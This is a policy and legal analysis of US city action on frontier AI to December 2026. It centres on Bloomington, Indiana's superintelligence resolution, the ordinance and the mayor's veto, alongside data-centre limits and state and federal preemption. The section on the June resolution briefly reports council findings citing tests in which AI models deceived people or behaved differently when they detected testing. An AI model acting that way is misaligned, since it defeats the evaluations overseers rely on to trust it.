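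An effect on federal arms policy is even harder to find. The United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals after the 1980s, but the end of the Cold War is a more obvious cause than the zones, which were a small part of the peace movement. Activists who credit the zones would have to show that they changed a federal decision. The contractors' leaked memos of 1990 do not show that anyone cancelled or delayed a weapon because of the zones.

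## City action on AI and Bloomington's superintelligence ban, to December 2026

By 2026, US cities had begun to legislate about AI, but mostly about data centers or the equipment that city departments use. Few had dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. KSAT reported that the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk on 5 October 2026, with witnesses from AI companies and people who had recently left them. A month later, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted to ban superintelligence.

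### Data centres

Many local governments have restricted data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. In the November 2026 midterm elections, communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them, according to a Tom's Hardware tally cited in Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. The tally leaves out moratoria (temporary halts) that councils passed without a public vote, so the total number of local restrictions is higher.

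Voters were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Landes warned against counting their votes as support for a ban on superintelligence. A town that rejects a large server campus is deciding what to allow nearby and who should pay for it.

The dispute in Minneapolis was typical. In 2026 the city council paused data centre construction and expansion for six months while city planners studied the effects, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center development pause approved by city council*. Downtown projects of less than 350,000 square feet were exempt. Aurin Chowdhury, a council member who supported the pause, said the industry had harmed communities of colour and places already affected by environmental injustice. "It's not anti-technology," she said. Linea Palmisano voted against the pause. She thought it was unnecessary because data centres take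 a long time to build, and she expected it to drive investors away.

The council then tried to write permanent rules. A complete ban failed, and members settled on an ordinance that passed 7 to 6. According to FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center ordinance vetoed by mayor*, each new data centre would have needed the council's approval and could have gone only into an existing building, above the second floor, and not as the building's main use. Operators would have had to disclose their energy and water use, limit noise and plan for closing the site. Those with more than 50,000 square feet would also have paid extra for renewable energy.

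Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance in November, calling it "a de facto ban". He argued that the city needed commercial property taxes to pay for its social programmes. The head of the Downtown Council, a business group, had urged him to veto it. He pointed out that one office building had just sold for $235 million, about eight times its earlier value, and attributed the increase to the AI data centre there. The city council voted 7 to 5 to override Frey but needed nine votes, as FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council fails to overturn mayor vetoes on police chief nomination* reports.

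None of the ordinance's reported terms depended on what the computers were used for. A data centre that stored hospital records would have needed the same approval as one that ran a frontier model, and residents could have kept using any model hosted elsewhere. If enough cities adopted such rules, they might make computing more expensive and slow AI development a little, but nobody in the Minneapolis debate is reported to have given that as a reason. One practical advantage of the rules over a ban on superintelligence was that inspectors can measure floor space, noise and electricity.

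### Bloomington's camera ban

On 14 October, three weeks before it voted on superintelligence, Bloomington's council voted unanimously to ban automated licence-plate readers, a technology the city could control (Indiana Public Media, *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers*, 2026). The ordinance also banned surveillance cameras whose footage might reach anyone outside the city government, including the supplier or another government agency. It let the city keep police body cameras and closed-circuit systems in parks.

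Bloomington installed license plate readers from Flock in 2024. In January 2026, residents protested that the authorities might use the cameras for immigration enforcement. In April, Mayor Kerry Thomson announced that the city had not renewed its contract. Isabel Piedmont-Smith, who cosponsored the superintelligence ban, said the city had to protect its residents from overreach by federal agencies.

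Chicago had used a similar tactic in 1986 when it refused to take part in planning for nuclear war. In both cases the city withheld something the federal government might want, and did not try to give the government orders. Bloomington's ban was also easy to enforce because it mostly required the city to take down its own equipment. Contractors had already removed the 11 licence-plate readers, and Piedmont-Smith expected four downtown cameras to come down within 60 days of the mayor's signature. The ordinance did not apply to the university's police or the state police, who also use licence-plate readers.

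Piedmont-Smith wanted the council to go on to write a general framework for judging surveillance technology, since both it and AI were changing quickly.

### The resolution of June 2026

Dave Rollo, the council member behind the superintelligence ban, first brought the council a resolution on the hazards of general AI in 2023, but it never came to a vote. About six hours before the meeting, the council's attorney told members that Indiana University was concerned about "potential impacts to technology-related research funding", according to B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. The university did not say what those impacts might be. Its vice provost for external relations, a former council member, attended the meeting but did not speak. The president of the local economic development corporation spoke at the meeting and described Bloomington as a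 hub on an "innovation corridor" between Indianapolis and the Navy's research centre at Crane.

Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had fought a binding ban in Cambridge in 1983, whereas Indiana University objected to a resolution that only stated an opinion. Even a statement of opinion can evidently draw opposition if a large local institution thinks the measure might put off its funders.

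Rollo had no such trouble three years later, when the council passed his new resolution 9 to 0 on 10 June 2026. He had contacted the university's Luddy School, where researchers were working on AI safety, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards*. The subject had also become far more familiar. Anthropic, a leading AI company, had just said it favoured a pause in AI development, and the council cited this among its reasons.

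The resolution concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the council defined as AI that would match and then surpass human abilities "in all domains". The full text, Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), begins with about twenty findings. Several describe a feared sequence in which AI systems write their own code, improve themselves faster and faster, and become a superintelligence that nobody can control. Others cite tests in which models deceived people or behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested. The council also quoted several well-known warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

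The drafting was careless in places. According to one finding, the computing used to train AI grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2019, doubling every 3.43 months. At that rate, growth of that size would take a little over five years, not seven. The error does not affect the argument, but it matters because the council was asking Congress to act on these findings.

The council asked federal representatives to halt AGI development unless it was guaranteed not to present "an extinction risk for humanity", and to seek international agreements to the same effect. It also called on other local governments to help raise awareness. The resolution instructed only the city clerk, who had to send copies to state and federal officials. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the resolution directed city officials to analyse the risks,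 but the text contains no such order.

The resolution was legally a request to Washington, like the nuclear freeze votes of the early 1980s. Thomson apparently signed it, since the city's copy has a handwritten date under the mayor's approval.

### What the ordinance prohibited

In October Rollo introduced Ordinance 2026-29, which would have made part of this policy binding. Seven of the nine council members attended the meeting on 4 November, and all seven voted for it.

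The Safe AI Forever Institute, which campaigned for the ban, posted what it presented as the central clause, and RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) reprinted it. The clause prohibited any person or corporation from distributing a superintelligence, permitting its distribution, or deploying it "into the premises of any citizen or business in our City". Superintelligence meant technology capable of improving itself autonomously and "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*. The ban did not target chatbots or other existing AI tools.

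A company could have broken this law without an office in Bloomington. RedState, a conservative opinion site, pointed out that a company could keep all its computers outside Indiana and still violate the ban by letting someone in the city use its app.

Neither the quoted clause nor WBIW's summary mentions developing a superintelligence. As the clause was worded, a laboratory could have trained a superintelligent model in Bloomington as long as nobody released or deployed it there. The nuclear-free zones, by contrast, mostly focused on the people who designed and built weapons.

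A ban on local distribution is poorly suited to the danger that worried Rollo. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten Bloomington wherever its developers had built it, and whether or not anyone in the city had the app. Nuclear-free zones had the same weakness, because forbidding warheads in a town did not protect it from a nuclear attack. Bloomington's ban is better suited to more ordinary harms, such as a product that defrauds its users or takes over their computers.

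The city could have imposed a fine of up to $2,500 a day for a continuing violation or referred a case to the county prosecutor, but it did not have to do either. Rollo wrote in a memo to his colleagues that the ordinance gave the city "complete enforcement discretion" and so created no financial liability. That discretion also meant that a future administration could ignore the ordinance without breaking any rule. Takoma Park's 1983 ordinance had addressed this problem by letting any citizen ask a court to stop a violation. Rollo thought local laws like his might help individuals sue AI companies for harm, though it is not clear that Bloomington's ordinance itself gave them a right to do so.

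The council meant the ban to be temporary. WBIW reported that it was supposed to fill a gap until the state or federal government legislated, and according to RedState it could expire once Indiana passed a suitable law.

### The rule for repealing it

Rollo's original draft would have required two steps to repeal the ban in any other way. Scientists would first have had to agree with 99.9999 percent certainty that superintelligence was safe, and then more than 95 percent of the city's registered voters would have had to vote for repeal.

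Anyone who didn't vote would have counted against repeal. With a turnout of two-thirds, as in Cambridge's 1983 vote, repeal would have failed even if everyone who voted had supported it. The city might also have been unable to hold the vote, since, as RedState pointed out, Indiana's Home Rule Act requires a city to have the legislature's express permission to conduct an election.

The two conditions probably came from a public statement organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Bloomington's June resolution cited the statement and gave the statement's second condition as strong public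 support. Almost 65,000 people signed, including eight Nobel laureates. Loose phrases such as "broad scientific consensus" help people with different views to sign an open letter. A law has to be more definite, but the numbers in Rollo's draft were so high that the ban was effectively unconditional.

News reports differ on whether the ordinance still contained the 95 percent rule when the council passed it. RedState described the rule as part of the law five days after the vote. Indiana Public Media reported that the council had amended the ordinance to remove both the rule and the possible fines for people who merely used a superintelligence.

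The local report is more likely to be right. Its reporter interviewed Rollo and described how the text had changed since October. RedState's writer could easily have relied on the earlier draft. RedState also advised the city to repeal the ban, which would have been nearly impossible under the rule it had just described. Neither report makes clear what happened to the requirement for scientific certainty.

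Removing the fines for users focused the law on the companies that develop and deploy the technology, which Rollo said had always been his intent. "We're not going after the users," he said. But the line between a user and a deployer isn't always clear. A Bloomington accounting firm that installed a superintelligent system for its staff would be a customer of the AI company, but it would also have deployed the system on its own premises.

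### Rollo's case for a law he could not enforce

Rollo conceded that the city could not currently enforce the ban, partly because experts disagree about what superintelligence is and when it will arrive. He still denied that the ban was only for show. He said a $2,500 daily fine from Bloomington would not matter to OpenAI, but he wanted people to imagine "a quilt work of hundreds of cities saying the same thing", which would force state and federal lawmakers to take the subject seriously.

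Michael Shuman had made a similar argument for nuclear-free zones, but he expected the zones to cost weapons makers money as well as embarrass them. Rollo relied almost entirely on publicity, so his plan would depend more on how many cities passed an ordinance than on how well any one ordinance worked.

If the aim was publicity, passing a law probably drew more attention to the view the council had already stated in June. The ordinance received national coverage and a large reaction from people who follow AI online. Supporters could also call it the first law anywhere to ban superintelligence, which they could not have said of a resolution.

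Much of the attention was unfriendly. Some critics of AI praised Bloomington for acting when higher governments had not, but other people called the vote "political theater" or said the city and its university would be left behind. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University who works on cybersecurity, said he had sent people articles about the ordinance and they had all "laughed out loud". His acquaintances are not a fair sample of the public, but ridicule is a risk for a plan that needs other councils to copy the idea, because their members would have to expect the same treatment.

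Outside campaigners helped with both the drafting and the publicity. Rollo consulted industry experts on the ordinance's provisions, according to WBIW. Peter Jensen, the president of the Safe AI Forever Institute, announced the result as "a win for humanity" and urged other cities to follow. He thanked four people for expert testimony:

- David Krueger, an AI safety researcher;
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI;
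- Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute;
- Peter Berezin, an investment strategist.

That was prominent support for a city council vote, but much less than Nuclear Free America had offered local campaigns in the 1980s. No other US city is known to have passed a similar ban by December 2026.

There is also little sign that Bloomington influenced Congress. Around the time of the vote, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI, a federal AI department and a permanent ban on superintelligence. But Landes traces her demands to two bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that were already in committee. Bloomington may still have added slightly to the pressure on Congress.

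### How would anyone know?

Cate called the ordinance "well intentioned, but likely to accomplish virtually nothing". He considered the risks of AI serious, especially for the economy, and agreed that governments should regulate it. He objected mainly to the definition. He compared the ban to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong", under which nobody could tell which drugs were illegal.

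Indiana Public Media listed Cate among the experts who think AI has already reached the threshold, while WBIW reported that superintelligence did not yet exist. Both claims could be right under different thresholds, which is the problem Cate described. A company would have had the same difficulty deciding whether the ordinance applied to its next model.

Rollo gave a more specific test. He said that AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of training new AI, that the share would probably reach "essentially" 100 percent soon, and that this was the threshold to avoid. The ordinance's definition instead concerned what a finished model could do, and a model trained entirely by AI systems might still be worse than people at many tasks. Only the company would know how much of the training work its AI had done, and no reported provision of the ordinance required it to tell the city.

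The bills in Congress had a more practical threshold. They would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, until a federal safety review was in place. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, because a better-designed model can do more with less, but a developer can tell whether its model exceeds the threshold. Bloomington could have used the same threshold, but the council did not want to ban large models that already existed, including some that people in the city were using.

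Drafters of the nuclear ordinances also had trouble with definitions, but mostly over borderline cases. Everyone agreed that a warhead counted, whereas people cannot agree on even a central example of superintelligence.

Even with a better definition, Bloomington would still have had trouble proving that software was superintelligent. RedState described a police officer who sees an app open on a business's computer. The officer could not tell from the screen whether the software behind it was superintelligent, and the city had no way to test the software or obtain it from a company in another state. Bloomington would have had to rely on a company's own announcements or on someone else's tests.

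### The mayor's veto

On 19 November Thomson announced that she would veto the ordinance. She acknowledged AI's risks but said that "passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle", according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*. She asked how the city would identify violations, what authority it had to regulate them and what enforcement would involve.

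Rollo argued that Bloomington had the authority to make its own rules on AGI because there was no state or federal law on it. A court might not have agreed, since the city's power would still have had to come from the state of Indiana.

Thomson was most troubled that the city might have to monitor private digital activity, just after it had strengthened its protections against government surveillance. The city had recently turned against licence-plate readers, and enforcing the ban could have meant checking which programs people ran on their computers.

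This objection was stronger against the original draft, which could have led to fines for users. After the council removed those fines, the city could have enforced the ban against a developer that publicly offered a superintelligent product in Bloomington, without looking at anyone's computer. The city would still have been tempted to monitor computers if it suspected a local business of deploying such a system privately. Thomson was right that the ordinance didn't rule this out, though the council could have done so by adding a sentence forbidding searches of private devices.

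The mayor had more reason than the council to worry about enforcement, because her administration would have had to do it. A council member could vote for the ban as a warning to Congress, relying on Rollo's assurance that the city would never have to enforce it. But if a resident had reported a violation, the police and the city's lawyers would have had to decide how to respond and defend that decision.

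Bloomington's council can override a veto with six votes. Indiana Public Media's *City council fails to override mayor's veto of Kirkwood Avenue closure* (2026) describes an attempt in July, when members voted 4 to 4 on an ordinance to close a downtown street to cars for part of each year. That ordinance had passed 5 to 4, so its supporters never had the six votes they needed. The superintelligence ban had passed with seven votes, so Rollo could have lost one supporter and still had enough to override a veto.

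There is no known attempt to override the veto. Rollo may have preferred to negotiate, since Thomson said she had spoken to him and "appreciated his openness to revisions". She wanted to work on "clear, enforceable safeguards" that would also support the city's research and technology businesses. Unless the council has since overridden her, the June resolution remains the city's only formal position on superintelligence.

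Cate had already suggested more practical measures by asking whether Bloomington had a privacy ombudsman, strict rules for cameras over its roads, and policies to guide the police and purchasing staff in buying digital technology. The council had voted for camera rules three weeks before the superintelligence ban. Even RedState's writer, who thought residents should decide what to run on their own computers, accepted that the city could control who logs in at its water plant and what software they install there.

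## What the law now lets a city do about frontier AI

When Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed Bloomington's superintelligence ban, she asked what authority the city had to regulate violations. A city's authority depends first on state law. By December 2026, California, Texas and Illinois had passed laws that limit what their cities can do about AI. Congress had debated preemption for more than a year but had not enacted it.

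### State limits on local AI rules

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also overrides any local rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that is "specifically related" to how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this, roughly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A Californian city that banned superintelligence to prevent human extinction would almost certainly lose in court. SB 53 would not stop a city from limiting noise from server buildings, because the limit would apply whatever the computers were doing.

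Illinois has a more direct rule in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". The state constitution lets the legislature take a subject away from home-rule cities if it does so expressly. Chicago, which banned nuclear weapons work in 1986, therefore could not now ban the training of a frontier model.

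The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the clause as prohibiting local governments from regulating AI, but the words it quotes cover only frontier models. A sentence in a draft of the bill would also have stopped cities from regulating disclosures about AI in commercial messages to consumers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* proposed deleting that sentence, which suggests that at least some legislators wanted to let cities act on other kinds of AI.

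In Texas, *H.B. No. 149* preempts any local "ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" on the use of AI systems. Training a model is arguably not using one, but a 2023 state law bars cities from regulating in any field that the state's business code already occupies, unless the state has authorised them to. HB 149 is part of that code, so a local ban on training would probably fail too. A city can presumably still pass a resolution that makes a request to Congress, since that regulates nobody. It is less clear whether a city can still write rules for its own police department's use of AI, because the clause, read literally, would forbid them.

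The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, does not mention local preemption. A court could still decide that the state had implicitly taken over the subject, so a city in New York would find it harder than a city in California to predict whether its ordinance would be preempted.

Indiana has no known statute aimed at local AI rules, and Bloomington would have relied on the state's Home Rule Act. The act lets a city use any power that state law does not expressly deny it or give to another body, but it also lists powers that cities do not have. A city generally cannot regulate conduct that a state agency already regulates, or fine anyone more than $2,500 for a first violation. Bloomington evidently set its maximum fine of $2,500 a day with that limit in mind. A city also cannot set the law for civil suits between private parties. Takoma Park had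 given residents a right to sue over violations of its nuclear ordinance, but this restriction would probably have stopped Bloomington from giving residents a right to sue AI companies.

More states may copy these clauses. In 1991 the US Supreme Court let the town of Casey, Wisconsin, require a permit for spraying pesticides, even though federal law already regulated pesticide use. But most states now prohibit local pesticide rules. A company facing different rules in hundreds of cities has good reason to lobby the state legislature, which can override them all with one law.

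### What Congress and the president have done

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee paper by opponents of the ban, warned that it would bind "every city and county" and block lawsuits by people injured or defrauded by AI systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

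President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In it he told several departments to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, objected that an executive order "can't block states". He was right that the order repealed nothing. It had to work through lawsuits and grant conditions, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

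The order also called for a draft preemption law that would not override child-safety rules, most rules about data-centre infrastructure or the states' own purchasing of AI. If Congress took the same approach to cities, they would keep their power over their own AI purchasing and most of their power over data-centre infrastructure, both of which they are well placed to handle.

The bill with the best prospects in Congress began as a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use them. A city could perhaps have restricted AI in local workplaces, but it could not have banned a training run. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors later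 split the draft, and that the part on the most powerful systems became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

The midterm elections changed the likely result. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses and that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. A city's ban on large training runs would be stricter than any federal reporting rule and might survive such a law, depending on how the law treated local governments. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress not to preempt state AI laws at all, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Their letter was about the states' authority, however, and a state that defends its own power against Washington can still deny that power to its cities.

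The federal government is also better prepared to sue than it was in the 1980s. On 5 November 2026, the day after Bloomington's vote, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate the department's civil litigation on the subject and take over the work of an AI task force set up in January. The memorandum creating the new task force dates from 13 October, so it was not a response to Bloomington. The department ignored nuclear-free zones for most of a decade, but it now has a group of lawyers who would be expected to notice a local ban.

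### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want Congress to do nationally what Bloomington's council tried to do. On 23 September 2026 they unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

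The bill addresses some of the problems that Bloomington's ordinance left open. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A regulator can test for those abilities more easily than for intelligence beyond any human's, but models can already deceive people, so much would depend on how the department set the thresholds.

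A company that broke the ban could lose its right to exist, and a person could spend up to 20 years in prison. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised its sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The Democratic victories in November improve the bill's chances of a hearing, but Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could veto it.

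### Is there an Atomic Energy Act for AI?

No federal law reserves AI safety regulation for the federal government, the way the Atomic Energy Act reserves regulation of radiation safety. As of December 2026, no federal agency licenses AI models and no statute sets rules for how developers must train them safely, so a city can openly say it is worried about residents' safety.

The Sanders-Casar bill, if passed, would probably change what the law lets a city do. It would give a federal department power to approve each advanced system, and a court could find that this left no room for local laws unless Congress expressly preserved them. A successful campaign for a national ban might therefore invalidate Bloomington's ordinance.

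The war powers are harder to rule out as a limit on cities, because the armed forces already use commercial AI. Congress included provisions on military and intelligence uses of AI in the 2026 defence authorisation act. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) mentions a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military was using the company's models.

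A frontier model has far more civilian uses than a missile guidance system. The Draper Laboratory's work in Cambridge had one real customer, the military, so banning it meant banning defence work. A limit on all large training runs would mostly affect companies that sell to businesses and the public, and a city could truthfully say that it was not aimed at the military. The Defense Department could also obtain its models from a developer in another city, and a court upheld Cambridge's nerve-gas rule on that reasoning.

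However, the same model might both draft school newsletters and help plan air strikes, so a city could not block the civilian use without also blocking the military one. If only three or four companies could build the model, and one of them trained it mainly at a site in the city, a ban might directly affect defence. The government's case would be stronger still if it had ordered the work under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence orders first. Unlike the contracts in the nerve-gas case, such an order would rest on a federal statute.

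A ban that covered only companies selling AI to the armed forces would be the hardest for a city to defend in court. After the King County airport case, a federal court could treat it as discrimination against the government's contractors. A general limit on model size would be much easier to defend, though a peace group might prefer the ban.

Opponents could also challenge a city's AI ordinance for conflicting with US foreign policy. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law about Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with the president's agreements with other governments. If the United States and China agreed on specific AI limits, an opponent could argue that a city's different limits undermined the agreement. A speech, such as Trump's to the United Nations, does not preempt an ordinance.

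### Pork, websites and free speech

Trump's executive order named interference with interstate commerce as one ground for challenging state AI laws. The Supreme Court had weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The case concerned a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. The state gets nearly all its pork from other states, so the law mainly changes how farmers elsewhere work, but the justices let it stand by five votes to four.

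All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a state law is invalid simply because it has large effects outside the state. They disagreed about an older test, under which a judge weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits and strikes it down if the burden is clearly excessive. Most of them thought this test still applied to laws like California's, but no majority favored striking down the California law.

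*Ross* would help a city that banned the sale of a certain kind of AI to its residents, because the city would be regulating sales within its limits and treating a company from Indiana the same as one from California. But a developer would find it harder to keep a website out of one city than a pork producer would to keep pork out of a state. Internet addresses can show roughly which metropolitan area a user is in, but not reliably whether the user is inside the city limits. To be safe, a developer might have to check every customer's home address or cut off the surrounding county. In 1997 a federal judge blocked a New York law on indecent internet material partly because website operators could not keep New Yorkers out. Developers would make a similar argument against a city's ban.

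The burden would fall on people outside the city, and the city would struggle to show a benefit to its own residents, since a local ban would not protect them from a superintelligence that escaped elsewhere. A ban aimed at fraud or dangerous workplace systems would do better on this test, because the city could point to harm that the ban might prevent.

A developer could challenge a local ban on AI products by arguing that a chatbot's answers are speech, and residents could argue that they have a right to read them. Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects those answers. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, but in 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of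 a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that a chatbot's output was protected speech. If a court did apply the First Amendment to a local ban, the city would probably have to show that the ban served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than it needed to.

A limit on training runs is safer from this objection because it applies to computing and electricity, regardless of what the model later produces. A developer might answer that it needs training to create speech, as a publisher needs a printing press. That argument is not frivolous, but it would apply to almost any regulation of a software company. A court could also throw out a fine under a ban on "superintelligence" if people cannot tell what the ban forbids. A simple numerical limit would avoid that problem.

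### Cambridge's rules on DNA research

The closest example of a city regulating research itself is Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976, seven years before the city's voters rejected the Nuclear Free Cambridge Act, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant-DNA experiments, in which scientists move genes from one organism into another. The plan called for the third of four levels of containment. Some Harvard biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, feared that a modified organism might escape and make people ill.

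Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June. On the same day the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued national safety guidelines. In July the council asked for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels. The council later extended it, and the universities complied.

The city then set up a review board of residents instead of specialists. Its members included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. They spent months hearing scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council turned their advice into an ordinance in February.

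Under the ordinance, anyone doing this research in Cambridge had to follow the NIH guidelines. On their own, the guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, so a private company could ignore them. The city also required extra training and monitoring, set up its own biohazards committee and banned experiments that required the highest level of containment. Harvard got its laboratory, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

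No court ruled on the ordinance, so it survived mainly because nobody with a reason to sue thought a lawsuit was worth the trouble. A laboratory could follow both the city's rules and the NIH's, and the extra precautions were a much smaller burden than losing the right to do the work. There was also no federal statute for the ordinance to conflict with. Members of Congress proposed national rules in 1977, some of which would have overridden local ones, but none passed. If anyone had sued, the city would have had the kind of health evidence that later persuaded the state's highest court to uphold the city's ban on nerve agents.

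Cambridge's procedure would suit a city with a frontier AI laboratory. The city could ask for a short pause, let a panel of residents hear the evidence, and then require the laboratory to follow a published safety standard and report to a local committee. California and Illinois have ruled out much of this for their cities, including San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Most cities in other states have no frontier laboratory. Cambridge could also reduce the danger to its residents by regulating buildings in the city, because an organism that escaped from Harvard would have reached them first, whereas a dangerous AI model could do them as much damage from a data centre in Texas.

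### Five measures for a city of 80,000

Suppose a city of 80,000 people has home rule, no AI laboratory and one proposed data centre. Its state has no law against local AI rules, and its council is considering five measures.

| Measure | Likely plaintiff | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration against superintelligence | Nobody | None |
| Ban on training runs above 10^26 operations | A developer or data-centre owner; perhaps the Justice Department | Interstate commerce; national defence |
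| Limit on data-centre permits | The applicant or landowner | State planning law; property rights |
| Procurement ban with waivers | A rejected bidder or a trade group | State bidding law; regulation through purchasing |
| Ban on investing in frontier developers | A pension-fund member or a state official | Duty to invest prudently |

The declaration would be legally safe even in California or Illinois, because it would only state the council's position publicly and would not regulate anyone.

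For the ban on training runs, the council could borrow SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A reasonable estimate for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, is 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, a developer would need about 29,000 of them running for 100 days to reach the threshold. With cooling, they might draw 40 megawatts, more than a third of the average electricity demand of a typical American city of this size. Newer chips would need less power, but nobody could hide such a run from the local utility. That makes the ban far easier to enforce than one on superintelligence, though the city would still need the company's records to tell training apart from other computing.

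The council would also have to decide whether the ban covers part of a training run split between several sites. If the proposed data centre is too small for frontier training, probably nobody could show the injury needed to sue, and the ordinance would stay on the books without affecting anyone, like Chicago's. If the site is large enough, the owner would have a strong reason to sue and might argue that the city had already approved the project. Even if the city won, the developer could train the model elsewhere and offer it to the city's residents over the internet.

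Limiting data-centre permits is the safest binding measure. American cities have controlled land use for a century, and a cap on floor space or power need not mention AI. A developer who was refused a permit could still argue that the city had ignored its own plan, acted arbitrarily or reduced the land's value so much that it owed compensation, so the council would need evidence about electricity, water and noise. If council members focused on human extinction at the hearing, the developer could use that to argue that the limit was really an AI regulation. The limit could not apply to a data centre that the federal government built on its own land.

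It would have the most visible effect of the five, since the building might not go up. Residents would then avoid the noise and lose the tax revenue. The effect on frontier AI would be small because another town might accept the same project.

The procurement ban would create the most work for city staff. Google and Microsoft develop large models, and they also sell the email, word processing and file storage that many city governments use. Amazon, another developer, rents out the servers on which other companies run their software. A payroll or police-records company may not develop models but may send its customers' text to one that OpenAI or Anthropic built. The city could still buy from that company if the ban covered only developers, but extending the ban to everyone who uses their models might leave very few suppliers. Cities also often buy software through dealers, so the council would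 need to cover indirect purchases, as Takoma Park does.

The council would probably have to grant a waiver for office software in the first year, much as Berkeley did for its police radios. Even without a waiver, losing the city's business would put little pressure on Microsoft. If the city has 700 employees and pays $300 a year for each one's software, Microsoft would lose $210,000 a year, less than a millionth of its revenue.

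A rejected bidder might not care about such a small contract, but a trade group might sue to discourage other cities. It could cite *Gould*, in which the Supreme Court treated Wisconsin's boycott as regulation. The city could answer that no federal statute like the one in that case governs AI developers. The argument that a boycott is regulation would be more dangerous to a city in Illinois, where the power to regulate frontier models belongs to the state.

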